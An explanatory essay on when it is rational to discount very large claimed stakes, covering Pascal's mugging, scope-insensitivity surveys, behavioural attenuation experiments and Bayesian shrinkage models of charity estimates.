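# Discounting claims of astronomical stakes: when is it rational to doubt very large numbers?

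## What is a claim of astronomical stakes, and what does it mean to discount one?

A claim of astronomical stakes says that some choice or event affects far more people than are now alive, usually the people or minds that might exist over the whole future. Philosophers and charitable donors use such claims to compare causes. If one cause might decide whether trillions of people ever live, and another would save a few thousand from malaria, the first seems more important even after a large allowance for error. Many people are nonetheless unmoved by such numbers, and one defence of this reaction is that a very large claimed number is probably too high. A magnitude discount lowers the number for that reason. The discount concerns beliefs about the size of a stake, so someone who applies it can still hold that future lives count as much as present ones, and that the billionth life matters as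 much as the first.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) made one such claim in *Astronomical Waste*, which estimated how many potential lives humanity loses while it delays settling its own region of the universe. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, holds about 10¹³ stars, that future technology could draw 10⁴² computer operations per second from each star, and that simulating one human mind takes 10¹⁷ operations per second. That gives about 10³⁸ potential lives lost per century of delay, or 10²⁹ per second. A more cautious estimate, with no simulated minds and ten billion biological people around each star, is still more than 10¹³ potential lives lost per second.

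Bostrom wrote that what matters is "not the exact numbers but the fact that they are huge". Galaxies last for billions of years, and people today could speed up settlement by years or decades at most, so he argued that the chance that settlement ever happens matters far more than its date. He estimated that reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of most of humanity's potential) by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. For a standard utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, reducing existential risk is therefore "priority number one, two, three and four". The argument assumes that welfare adds up across people and does not lose value with time, though Bostrom thinks that weaker versions of both assumptions would be enough. A reader can accept all of this and still ask whether 10³⁸ is anywhere near right, and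 whether a particular person can do anything now to change the odds.

### Expected value, priors and likelihood ratios

The argument that large stakes make something a priority relies on expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A certain rescue of four people has an expected value of four lives, and a one-in-ten chance of rescuing fifty has an expected value of five, so the gamble ranks higher. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, describes this as the standard way to rank options and draws out the uncomfortable consequence that people should give up enormous good in the present for an astronomical payoff later, even if the probability of success is around 10⁻³⁰. Tarsney responds by looking for a different rule of choice, whereas someone who applies a magnitude discount keeps the expected value rule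 but disputes the numbers that go into it.

Some of those numbers are probabilities, which depend on a prior and on evidence. The prior is the probability of a claim before one considers the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a charity says that its new project will save 1,000 lives, but only one in 100 projects of this sort does so and the rest save nobody. The prior odds are 1 to 99, and the expected value is 10 lives. An auditor then approves the project. If auditors approve nine in ten of the projects that work and one in ten of those that fail, the likelihood ratio is 9. The odds become 9 to 99, which is a probability of 1 in 12, and the expected value rises to about 83 lives. Each bit of evidence doubles the odds, so this approval provides slightly more than three bits, whereas approval from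 an auditor who approves every project would provide none.

### Pascal's mugging

Much of the debate over doubting large numbers goes back to a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger with no evidence promises or threatens something so vast that expected value seems to require paying. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, published it in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*. The stranger threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless given five dollars. In this notation, 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, about 7.6 trillion. The next number, 3↑↑↑3, is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) about 7.6 trillion levels high, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is too large to describe in any useful way.

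Yudkowsky chose 3↑↑↑↑3 because it takes only a few symbols to write. Formal versions of Occam's razor give less probability to hypotheses that take longer to describe, but making a threat slightly longer can increase the number in it far more than it reduces the threat's probability. The story about magic powers is very improbable, but not nearly improbable enough to offset a number as large as 3↑↑↑↑3. Yudkowsky feared that if an AI were built to reason this way, tiny differences between tiny probabilities would determine everything it did. He would not have paid the five dollars himself, and would sooner have questioned his own grasp of rationality, but he had no solution.

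Bostrom (2009) turned the threat into an offer in *Pascal's mugging*. His mugger has forgotten to bring a gun, so he asks Pascal to hand over his wallet tonight in return for ten times its contents, or 100 livres, tomorrow. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at one in 1,000. The mugger then raises the offer to 2,000 times the contents, or 20,000 livres. Pascal reasonably replies that his estimate applied only to the first offer. He thinks the mugger is much less likely to return with 20,000 livres, and doubts that he even has that much.

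The mugger now offers happiness instead of money. He says he can produce any finite amount of it by magic, and asks Pascal how likely it is that he has such powers and will keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in ten quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) happy days in exchange for the wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. The offer has an expected value of 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸, or 100 happy days. Pascal can see no flaw in the mathematics and hands the wallet over.

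Pascal lost when he gave a single probability for every possible promise. *Counting on numbers*, Peter Baumann's reply to Bostrom, compares this to a game in which two players each name a number and the higher number wins, so few people would agree to go first. *Pascal's mugging and the order of quantification*, a LessWrong forum post, explains the mistake in logical terms. The mugger argues that for any probability there is a promise large enough to outweigh it, but the probability ought to depend on the promise. People might believe a stranger who offers an easy way to turn $10 into $20, but they would be warier if he promised $200 and would immediately dismiss a promise of a fortune.

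Pascal reasoned this way about the 20,000 livres, and he could reason the same way about the happy days. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* objects that magic is different. If one mechanism could produce any amount, then belief should track the chance that the mechanism exists, which doesn't change with the number of days the mugger promises. The objection has some force, because a fixed chance of unlimited power above zero keeps the probability from falling below that level, and some promise will be large enough to outweigh the improbability. If Pascal wants to keep maximising expected value without a limit on how much happiness can count, he has to either give unlimited power zero probability or treat the size of the promise as a sign of lying, since a liar can promise a larger number just as easily.

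Probabilities this small are also very hard to estimate. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues Bostrom's dialogue by adding a friend, who points out that if the true probability were 10⁻¹⁹, the same offer would be worth a tenth of a happy day and Pascal should have kept his wallet. Such mistakes don't cancel out, because a person who is as likely to guess ten times too high as ten times too low will guess too high on average. If the true probability is 10⁻¹⁵, for example, guesses of 10⁻¹⁶, 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻¹⁴ average about 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁵. Pascal can plan ahead for this and mark down many of the offers he meets, but Russell's calculation still leaves some offers large enough to accept.

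The mugger doesn't need to claim magical powers, either. In *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again*, he argues from published estimates of humanity's future. Earth should remain habitable for around a billion years. If a billion people are alive at any time and each lives about a century, ten quadrillion people could come to exist. Pascal suspects that the mugger has fabricated the documents, but he checks online and finds that they are real. A sceptic then needs a better reason to doubt the argument than the mugger's bad character.

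### Three explanations of a flat response

People's concern or willingness to pay often rises little or not at all as the number of people affected rises, so they respond to a million lives much as they do to a thousand. Psychologists call this scope insensitivity. In *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk* (Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler, 2026), participants who divided hypothetical aid money allocated about £13,000 for a single life but about £7 per person in groups of over 10,000. A £100,000 cap on each project explains only part of this drop.

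One possible explanation is that people don't grasp how large the number is. Someone to whom a million and a billion both mean "a lot" will treat them alike without having decided anything about the value of lives. *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences* (2024) tries to isolate this effect with a task in which participants only compare numbers, so generosity plays no part in their choices. Its statistical model attributes the difference between its experimental groups to biased perception of numerical size.

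People may also understand the number but value each additional life less. Slovic's *Valuing life* describes how people vigorously protect a life when it is the only one at risk, but the same life loses its value when it is one of many in a larger tragedy. *Scope Insensitivity* (Dickert, Västfjäll and colleagues, 2015) expresses such patterns as formulas, where X is the response to one victim and N is the number of victims. If every life is valued equally, the response is X × N. Under what the paper calls psychophysical numbing, a loss of sensitivity like the one in sight and hearing, the response is X × Nᵇ with b between 0 and 1, so it rises more and more slowly as N grows. If compassion collapses altogether, the response is X × N⁻ᵇ, which falls as N grows.

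Or people may understand the number and value every life equally, but not believe what they are told. McKenzie, Wixted and Noelle (2004) argued that psychologists should take participants' scepticism seriously as a source of apparent errors, since more believable set-ups can bring participants' answers closer to the textbook ones.

Of these explanations, only disbelief is a magnitude discount. Doubting a number may be correct, whereas failing to grasp one is an error, and valuing the billionth life less is a moral position that conflicts with the view that all lives count equally. A trustworthy count of the victims should help distinguish doubters from the rest, because it gives them a reason to care more that it doesn't give someone who already accepted the count but cared less about each person in it.

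### Concern as number times belief

Suppose someone who values all lives equally hears that N lives are at stake. Let p(N) be the probability that the claim is true and that the proposed action would decide the outcome. Their concern should then be proportional to N × p(N). This is a simplification because it assumes that no lives are at stake if the claim is false. A claim that a billion lives are at stake may be false because the true figure is a million, and a full calculation would add up all such possibilities.

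If p(N) is the same for every N, concern rises in proportion to N. If p(N) falls as N grows, the effect on concern depends on how fast p(N) falls. The table shows concern, in expected lives, when p(N) falls as 1/√N, 1/N or 1/N².

| Lives claimed | Belief falls as 1/√N | Belief falls as 1/N | Belief falls as 1/N² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | belief 1 in 32; concern 32 | belief 1 in 1,000; concern 1 | belief 1 in 1 million; concern 0.001 |
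| 1 million | belief 1 in 1,000; concern 1,000 | belief 1 in 1 million; concern 1 | belief 1 in 1 trillion; concern 0.000001 |
| 1 billion | belief 1 in 31,600; concern 31,600 | belief 1 in 1 billion; concern 1 | belief 1 in 10¹⁸; concern 0.000000001 |

These figures assume full belief in a claim about one life. Starting with less than full belief would shrink every entry by the same factor without changing the pattern.

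If the listener gives a claim about N lives a probability of 1/√N, the billion-life claim has only one chance in 31,600 of being true, but the listener should still care about it a thousand times as much as about the thousand-life claim. Doubt that grows with the number justifies caring equally about both claims only if it grows as fast as the number does.

If the probability we assign to a claim falls as 1/N, the claim warrants the same concern however large N is. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends a prior of this kind, partly because it doesn't rule out acting on ordinary long shots. In a close election with N voters, one vote has roughly a 1/N chance of changing a result that matters to roughly N people, and voting can still be worth the trouble.

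With a discount of 1/N², a larger claim deserves less concern than a smaller one. Holden Karnofsky defended this result for the mugger's case in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), published by the charity evaluator GiveWell. He argued that a threat to harm one person unless someone pays $10 should carry more weight than a threat to harm 100. In his model, a claim's possible error is as large as the claim itself, and the corrected value of a large claim is close to 1 divided by the claimed value. The table's last column shows the same pattern.

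Feeling can produce the same curves as belief. A person whose belief falls as 1/√N responds exactly like one who believes every claim and has a numbing exponent of b = 0.5 in the formula that Dickert and colleagues used. If belief falls faster than 1/N, the response shrinks as N grows, as it does in the collapse of compassion. A graph of donations against victims therefore cannot alone show whether donors doubted the numbers or cared less.

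### Two grounds for belief to fall

The formula leaves open whether p(N) should fall. Someone might make it fall steeply just to avoid paying muggers, and *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* concedes that this looks like motivated reasoning, since people ought to form beliefs first and base decisions on them. The author responds that Occam's razor also rests on an assumption people adopt because they cannot get by without it. A commenter objected that usefulness gives little reason to prefer the razor to slightly different rules, and the author admitted having no good answer. A magnitude discount is easier to justify if there is a reason for it other than convenience.

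One reason to discount such a claim is that the number may be exaggerated. Someone who multiplies several rough guesses can reach an enormous figure through error alone, and a fundraiser or a mugger can choose a number for effect. GiveWell argues that people should more or less discard an extravagant estimate with little evidence behind it, because they already know from experience roughly how much a single action tends to achieve. One reader of Yudkowsky's post commented that even a mugger who could carry out his threat would do well to overstate it by a factor of 10 or 100 and ask for more money.

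A separate reason to doubt such claims, which doesn't depend on anyone lying or miscalculating, is that positions of vast influence are rare. *Reply To (Eliezer Yudkowsky): Pascal’s Muggle Infinitesimal Priors and Strong Evidence* begins with a passer-by who turns down a mugger by asking "who am I to have such a great impact upon events?" If each person in control holds the fate of N others, someone with no special information should expect to be among the N.

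The two grounds apply to different parts of Bostrom's argument about settling space. Exaggeration concerns his figure of 10³⁸ lives per century, which depends on how much computing power he expected from each star and how much he allowed for each mind. Better engineering knowledge could settle whether that figure is too high. The rarity of influence concerns whether the people he addressed, out of everyone who might ever live, can alter the chance of settlement, and that doubt would remain even if the figure were exactly right.

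## Do people who respond weakly to large numbers doubt the numbers?

Payments alone cannot show whether people doubt a large number, so researchers also have to find out what people believe. The best-known experiment on scope insensitivity recorded payments but little about belief. Researchers asked about belief directly in later surveys.

### The bird study

The experiment grew out of the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill. Exxon expected officials to price the damage with contingent valuation, a survey method that asks people what they would pay for something that has no market price. The company hired economists to study the method's accuracy, and Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) reported the results in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*. Exxon stood to gain if the method looked unreliable, although Desvousges later wrote that he had expected the survey to pass the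 test.

In 1991, recruiters approached shoppers in two malls in Georgia, and 1,205 people completed a questionnaire about migratory waterfowl that die in open ponds of waste oil. They read about a proposed rule that would make owners cover the ponds with wire netting, and that oil companies would pass on the cost. They then stated the most their household would agree to pay each year, in higher prices, to prevent the deaths. Each person saw one of three versions, chosen at random, in which the netting would save about 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year.

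The average payments were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in all three groups. No two groups differed by a statistically significant amount. The average payment was 10% higher when the number of birds was a hundred times larger. That corresponds to an exponent of about 0.02 in the numbing formula from Dickert and colleagues, where 1 would mean a proportional response.

Such a flat response is hard to explain by doubt alone. Suppose a respondent valued every bird equally and fully believed the claim about 2,000 birds. They would have to give the larger claim a probability of about 1% to offer only 10% more for 200,000 birds. But 200,000 was a plausible figure. Estimates of the birds killed by the Exxon Valdez spill ran as high as 250,000, and the questionnaire stated the pond deaths as a fact about 1989.

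The questionnaire's wording suggests other explanations for the weak response. It gave each number of birds alongside its share of the 8.5 million waterfowl on that migration route, as "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" or "about 2 percent", so a reader who thought in percentages saw a small problem in every version. In early trials, many participants had also tried to guess what a programme would cost instead of deciding what it was worth to them. The economists added a sentence to discourage this, but anyone who still estimated the cost of the netting had little reason to consider the number of birds.

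In one questionnaire item close to a test of belief, people said whether they agreed that covering the ponds would not significantly affect the waterfowl population. Their answers did not predict what they would pay in any of the three versions. People who agreed that any waterfowl death is a serious problem offered roughly $40 to $60 more in the economists' statistical models, which suggests that attitudes to the cause influenced payments more than the count did. However, neither item measured whether people believed the number of deaths. Desvousges and colleagues also removed some sceptics before calculating the averages. They counted people who offered nothing because they thought the netting would not work as protesters, along with people who objected to the survey on other grounds, so the flat averages come from respondents who had not rejected the plan outright.

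### Surveys that measured belief

Economists who use these surveys have long worried that respondents might pay more for a small project than a large one because they think the small one is more likely to succeed. They call this "probability of provision bias", though it can be sensible reasoning on the respondent's part. It is the closest thing in this literature to a magnitude discount.

*Investigating Insensitivity to Scope* (Powe and Bateman, 2004) tested this idea by asking some people whether they would pay to protect a whole wetland and others whether they would pay to protect part of it. The answers gave mixed evidence that people would pay more for the whole. The difference became highly statistically significant once the analysis accounted for how realistic people thought each scheme was. Doubt had therefore hidden a real response to size. But a highly significant difference can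 still be small, so the result does not establish that people who found the schemes realistic would have paid in proportion to the area.

A Norwegian survey offers a way to estimate how much doubt matters. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, analysed answers from 1,400 people about oil spills in the Lofoten Archipelago, on Norway's Arctic coast. Respondents read that a shipping accident was certain to cause a spill within ten years unless the government took extra precautions. Each person read about a spill of one of four sizes and said whether they would pay a particular annual tax to prevent it. The smallest spill would soil 5 kilometres of coast and the largest 400, and larger spills would kill more birds and seals.

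From the smallest spill to the largest, people were willing to pay an estimated 1,086, 1,418, 1,639 and 1,869 Norwegian kroner a year (about $116 to $200) to prevent it. The largest spill would soil 80 times as much coast as the smallest, but people would pay only 1.7 times as much to prevent it. Although the questionnaire had called the spill certain, respondents later rated its likelihood at 54%, 43%, 33% and 27% on average, in the same order. They doubted what they had read, and they doubted the larger spills more.

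Lopes and Kipperberg then estimated what people would have paid if they had considered all four spills equally likely. They measured the response with an elasticity, the percentage change in payment for each 1% change in the size of the spill, so a proportional response has an elasticity of 1. After the correction, the average elasticity over all pairs of spills rose from 0.18 to 0.30, and the elasticity between the smallest and largest spills rose from 0.27 to 0.41. Unequal belief therefore explains between 15% and 20% of the gap between the original response and a proportional one.

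A simpler calculation gives a similar answer. Reported belief fell by half while the length of soiled coast rose 80-fold. Someone who valued each kilometre equally, and discounted the claim only for that drop in belief, would have paid 40 times as much to prevent the largest spill as to prevent the smallest. Belief also fell far more slowly than in the slowest decline considered earlier, 1/√N, under which an 80-fold increase would have cut it to about a ninth.

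These figures are rough. The uncorrected elasticity fell from 0.18 to 0.06 under a statistical method that makes fewer assumptions about how payments vary between people. Respondents gave their probabilities after answering the payment question, so some may have been justifying their answer. They also rated all four spill sizes together, which may have prompted comparisons they did not make when thinking about a single spill. The rest of the gap may be reasonable. Lopes and Kipperberg suggest that any serious spill might spoil Lofoten in Norwegians' eyes, which would justify paying almost as much to prevent a small spill as a large one.

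Some respondents had more general doubts, thinking that their answers would not influence policy, that no spill would happen, or that the money would not go to the right purpose. Allowing for these attitudes raised the estimated payments but left the elasticity almost unchanged, at 0.17. One would expect this from doubt that applies equally to claims of every size, since it lowers all payments without making them less sensitive to size.

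### How an unsure mind flattens its response

A weak response to large numbers may come partly from people's uncertainty about their own perceptions and judgments, and not only from doubt about the world. Someone who reads a large number and forms only a vague impression of its size can sensibly combine that impression with an expectation about how large such numbers usually are. If the mind works with ratios and gives the impression and the expectation equal weight, a number 100 times as large will seem only 10 times as large, even to a person who believes the stated number. The economists Khaw, Li and Woodford have used models of noisy perception like this one to explain choices about risk.

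People can also perceive a number accurately but be unsure what to do about it. In *Behavioral Attenuation*, Enke, Graeber and colleagues (2025) describe the average decision as λ × (the person's best decision) + (1 − λ) × (a default decision). The default is what the person would choose before learning the number, and λ falls from 1 towards 0 as the person becomes less sure which decision is best.

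Suppose someone would conclude, after perfect reflection, that preventing 100 illnesses is worth $10 and preventing 10,000 is worth $1,000, and that their default answer is $100. If λ, the weight on the reflective answer, is one half, they pay $55 and $550, so a hundredfold difference in illnesses produces a tenfold difference in dollars. If λ is one tenth, they pay $91 and $190. In both cases they overpay for the small cause and underpay for the large one, whereas someone who merely suspects that large numbers are exaggerated has no reason to overpay for the small cause.

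Enke and colleagues tested the idea in 30 main experiments, most with about 250 participants. In one, people said how much a vaccine would be worth to society as the number of illnesses it prevented changed from round to round. Others varied the wage for a dull task, the number of packs of pasta on offer, or the benefit to a group when one member contributed money. After each decision, participants stated the chance that it was not their best one, given their preferences and information. A comprehension check made sure they understood that the question was about their own judgment, not about outside matters such as whether the researchers would pay them.

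In 28 of the 30 experiments, people who were less sure of their decisions responded less to the number they were given, and the vaccine experiment showed one of the clearest links. On average, the response was 33% weaker when people put their chance of error at 50% than when they put it at zero. *Behavioral attenuation* (Enke, Graeber and colleagues, 2026), the revised version of the paper, reports the same pattern in 93% of the experiments. Raising the stakes tenfold in five of the experiments made little difference, so carelessness over small sums is not an obvious explanation.

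Even a response weakened by a third is much stronger than the one in the bird study, which was close to zero. This may be partly because participants in most of the attenuation experiments answered eleven rounds with different numbers, so they could see that the number was what changed, while each shopper in the Georgia bird study saw only one number. The size of the effect also varied widely between tasks, and in the wage experiment the same increase in uncertainty weakened the response by 87%.

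These are correlations, and people who feel unsure may differ from others in many ways. *Cognitive Uncertainty* (Enke and Graeber, 2023) provides more direct evidence from experiments on risky choices, beliefs and economic forecasts. Uncertain participants responded too weakly to the probabilities in a problem, whether their uncertainty arose on its own or because the experimenters had made the problem complex. Extra complexity makes it harder to work out what to do with a stated probability, but it gives people no new reason to distrust it.

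### Predictions that separate doubt from insensitivity

The two explanations give similar curves, but they differ about what should happen when the circumstances change.

| Change in circumstances | Someone who doubts the number | Someone unsure how to respond to it |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted auditor confirms the number | Responds more, above all to large claims | Changes little |
| Better evidence replaces weak evidence | Responds more, above all to large claims | Changes little |
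| A chance arises to check the number | Wants to check, especially when much depends on it | Has less use for the check |
| The number is small and nobody disputes it | Responds in proportion | Still responds too weakly |
| A small and a large number appear side by side | Changes little | May respond more to the difference |
| The decision becomes harder but the number stays the same | Changes little | Responds less |

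Making the decision harder could also distinguish people who are unsure from people who value each additional life less, because only the unsure people should then respond less to large numbers.

People also respond weakly to small, undisputed numbers, which counts against doubt as a general explanation. In eight of the experiments by Enke and colleagues, participants had the information needed to work out the correct answer. In one, they divided training time between two horses, and the instructions specified what share of each horse's prize money they would receive. The task involved no fundraiser to distrust and no moral disagreement about the value of a horse, yet participants adjusted their time too little as the shares changed. Participants responded too weakly in all eight tasks, and those who felt unsure responded more weakly still.

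Surveys about nature show something similar at modest sizes. The average payment in the bird study did not rise between 2,000 and 20,000 birds, though both numbers are easy to believe. Lopes and Kipperberg cite a study by Kontoleon and Swanson in which people would pay $0.72 per hectare for the first five hectares of giant panda habitat, and almost nothing for an extra hectare once the total reached 200. A 200-hectare reserve is also easy to believe in. The respondents may reasonably have thought it was large enough, but in that case their flat response reflected a judgment about value rather than doubt about the number.

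Evidence conflicts on whether people respond more to size when they can compare sizes side by side. In his foreword to the second edition of the bird study, Kevin Boyle notes that shoppers normally see the alternatives they are choosing between, and cites work by Foster and Mourato in which people responded more to size when they chose among several options. If comparison alone strengthens the response, disbelief probably wasn't what weakened it, because seeing a second number does not make the first more credible. However, Enke and colleagues found only mixed evidence that comparison helped in two follow-up experiments. Navrud and colleagues asked Norwegians about all four sizes of the Lofoten spill and obtained almost the same payments as the survey that showed each person only one size. That match is only suggestive, because Navrud and colleagues asked about a one-time tax payment and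 the other survey asked about an annual one.

The prediction about a trusted auditor bears most directly on the defence, but the surveys tested it only indirectly. Powe and Bateman, and Lopes and Kipperberg, adjusted statistically for existing differences in belief. Believers may also differ from sceptics in other ways; someone who loves a wetland, for example, may find it easier to believe that a plan to save it will work. A cleaner experiment would give everyone the same claims and randomly choose who also receives an independent count. If the defence is right, confirmation should raise payments for the large claim by a greater proportion than payments for the small one. Researchers would need to check that participants believed the count, because the Norwegian questionnaire described a spill as certain and people still gave even the smallest one a probability of only 54%.

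This experiment might fail to identify some sincere doubters, because people also respond too weakly to the quality of evidence. In one task from Enke and colleagues, participants estimated an unknown quantity from two messengers' reports. They knew how many pieces of information each messenger had seen, but gave the better-informed one too little extra weight. In another task, participants adjusted their beliefs too little as a signal became more accurate. A donor who disbelieved a charity's figure might therefore react only slightly to an excellent audit, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the donor had never cared about the number.

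Willingness to check may be easier to interpret, since it requires people to act on their doubts. Enke and colleagues asked participants what they would pay for a clue about a coin toss, and on average they offered more for more accurate clues, but the stakes in a coin toss do not grow with a claimed number of victims. To test the defence, an experiment could offer donors an audit of a charity's claim for a small fee and vary the number of lives in the claim. Donors who care about every life but suspect exaggeration should often buy the audit if confirming the number would lead them to give much more. If they decline it and give the same amount whatever the number, doubt is a less plausible explanation for their response.

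## Why should a very large estimate be marked down more than a modest one?

Suppose one restaurant has three online reviews that average 5 stars, and another has 200 that average 4.75. The second is probably the safer choice, because three perfect scores could all come from the same unusually good evening. GiveWell used this comparison to explain why donors should not take rough estimates literally. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate corrects for small numbers of reviews by adding ten imaginary ones to each beer's total, each at the site's average score of 3.66. Under that rule, the first restaurant would score (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) ÷ 13, or 3.97, and the second would score 4.70.

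Statisticians call this shrinkage. They move a noisy estimate toward the prior average, and further when the estimate is less reliable. Shrinkage alone doesn't single out large numbers. The beer formula gives three reviews the same weight whether they are glowing or terrible, and it pulls a terrible score up. Justifying a heavier markdown for large claims requires further assumptions about how errors grow and how rare great successes are.

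### Karnofsky's adjustment

Karnofsky asked Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, to work out the right adjustment for estimates of how much good a donation does. The prior in Amodei's model describes how much good such actions usually do. It is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1, so about two thirds of actions have values between −1 and 1. An estimate X equals the true value t plus an error, which is also normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of s.

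Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possible t by the probability of getting the estimate X if t is true. The result is proportional to

e^(−t²/2) × e^(−(X − t)²/(2s²)).

The most probable t is the one that makes t² + (X − t)²/s² as small as possible. The first term is a penalty for straying from experience, and the other is a penalty for straying from the estimate. Their sum is smallest where t = (X − t)/s², which rearranges to

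t = X/(1 + s²).

Multiplying two bell curves gives another bell curve. Because it is symmetrical, its peak is also its mean. If the estimate is as reliable as the prior (s = 1), the adjusted value is half the claimed value.

Karnofsky assumed that the error in a mugger's threat is as large as the claim, so s equals X and the adjusted value becomes X/(X² + 1). The table compares this with two other assumptions about the error.

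| Claimed value X | Adjusted value if the error is X | Adjusted value if the error is √X | Adjusted value if the error is always 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.099 | 0.91 | 0.099 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 9.9 |

If the error is fixed at 10, every claim loses about 99% of its value, so a claim of 1,000 still deserves a hundred times as much concern as a claim of 10. If the error grows as √X, the adjusted value is X/(1 + X), which levels off at 1, so beyond a certain point the size of the claim stops mattering. Larger claims deserve less concern only if the error grows faster than √X, as it does in Karnofsky's example.

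His assumption fits the case of a mugger because it makes the threat almost worthless as evidence. An estimate of X with an error of X is only one standard deviation from zero. It is about 1.65 times as probable if the true value is X as if it is zero, which is less than one bit of evidence however large X is. Under the prior, a value of 10 is about 10²² times less probable than a value of 0. So naming a larger number makes the mugger's claim less probable without adding evidence for it.

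A charity can do better than the mugger by producing more evidence. If n independent estimates all come out at X, and each has an error of X, their average has an error of X/√n and the adjusted value is X/(1 + X²/n). When X is 10, the adjusted value is 0.099 with one estimate and 5 with a hundred. In a follow-up post, GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* (2011), Karnofsky made this point and said he puts much more weight on conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis support. The estimates have to be independent, so a hundred analysts who copy the same guess about the future population count as one estimate.

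One of Karnofsky's examples shows a weakness in the model. The formula adjusts an estimate of 10, with an error of only 1, down to 5. In a comment on a LessWrong copy of the GiveWell post, Yudkowsky objected that the prior and the estimate hardly overlap, so they can't both be right. If the model were correct, an estimate that high would turn up less than once in a trillion tries. Anyone who saw one should suspect that the prior was wrong, rather than settle on a compromise that both the prior and the estimate make very improbable.

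### Values that span many orders of magnitude

Some actions do thousands of times as much good as others, so a bell curve may describe them poorly. Karnofsky said that his analysis would extend to a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve. Errors then multiply the true value instead of adding to it, so an estimate might be ten times too high or ten times too low. This fits claims like Bostrom's 10³⁸ lives per century, where a tenfold mistake about the computing power of a star also makes the final figure wrong by a factor of ten.

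The weighting now applies to logarithms. Let σ be the standard deviation of the logarithm of the true values, let s be the same for the errors, and measure value in units of the median action. The estimate gets a weight of k = σ²/(σ² + s²). Multiplying a logarithm by k raises the number itself to the power k, so the adjusted median is Xᵏ. The mean is higher, because a log-normal distribution has a long upper tail. With natural logarithms,

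adjusted mean = Xᵏ × e^(ks²/2).

Suppose that true values and errors both have a spread of a factor of ten. Then k is one half and the constant at the end is about 3.8. A claim of a million falls to about 3,800, and a claim of a trillion to about 3.8 million. The larger claim shrinks about 270,000-fold and the smaller one only about 270-fold, but the larger claim still deserves a thousand times as much concern. Errors in this model are already proportional to the true value, because being wrong by a factor of ten is a bigger mistake about a large number than about a small one. Karnofsky's stronger result, in which larger claims deserve less concern, therefore also depends on the thin tail of the normal distribution.

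The constant can be enormous. If both spreads are three orders of magnitude, k is still one half, and a claim of a million has an adjusted median of 1,000. But its adjusted mean is about 150 million, or 150 times the claim. Most of that mean comes from the roughly 1% chance that the true value exceeds 100 million. A prior this wide may describe anyone's experience badly, since it implies that the average action does about 20 billion times as much good as the median one. But someone who adopts it to acknowledge their ignorance will raise many estimates.

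The mean and median of log-normal errors are easy to confuse. Guy Srinivasan, a reader of the GiveWell post, noticed that Amodei's write-up described the errors as having a mean of one, although its other assumptions gave them a median of one. Srinivasan redid the calculation with a mean of one and reported that a large adjusted value was still very hard to get when the measurement was uncertain enough.

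Priors with even fatter tails weaken the discount further. Under a power law, the chance that an action is worth more than X falls as 1/Xᵅ. If the constant α is 1.5, about one action in 32 is worth more than 10 and one in 32,000 is worth more than 1,000. Under Karnofsky's normal prior, the chance of a value above 10 is less than 1 in 10²³. If someone estimates a value of 1,000, with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 10, the normal prior reduces the estimate to 9.9, whereas the power law lowers it by only about 0.25. Values near 1,000 are rare under the power law, but an error of 990 is so much rarer that the estimate must be roughly right.

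Errors can have fat tails too, because one false assumption can make an estimate wrong by a factor of a million. Suppose the chance of a true value above X is 1/X², and the chance of an upward error above X is 1/X^1.5. An estimate of a million is then about 750 times as likely to come from a huge error as from a huge true value, and its adjusted value is about 1,300. A claim a hundred times larger would deserve about ten times as much concern. Whether to dismiss an enormous estimate depends on how common errors of that size are relative to true values of that size.

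Data on charities don't settle the shape of the prior. In a comment on the GiveWell post, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed with shrinkage but objected that health programmes in poor countries don't follow a log-normal distribution, because some do harm and others save so much money that they cost nothing overall. Another reader, David Barry, showed how much the width of the prior matters. He took an estimate of $100 per life saved for charities that treat a parasitic disease, and assumed that only the best 5% do that well. A typical one then spends about $4,500 per life if the middle 95% of such charities span four orders of magnitude in cost-effectiveness, but only about $260 if they span one.

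### The optimizer's curse

Large estimates also deserve extra doubt because they often come to people's attention by being the highest of several. Suppose three charities would each save 100 lives, and an evaluator's estimate for each is equally likely to be 50 too high or 50 too low. Each estimate is right on average. But the evaluator recommends the charity with the highest estimate, and that estimate is 150 unless all three come out low, which happens one time in eight. The highest estimate therefore averages 137.5, so donors who follow it will on average save fewer lives than they expected.

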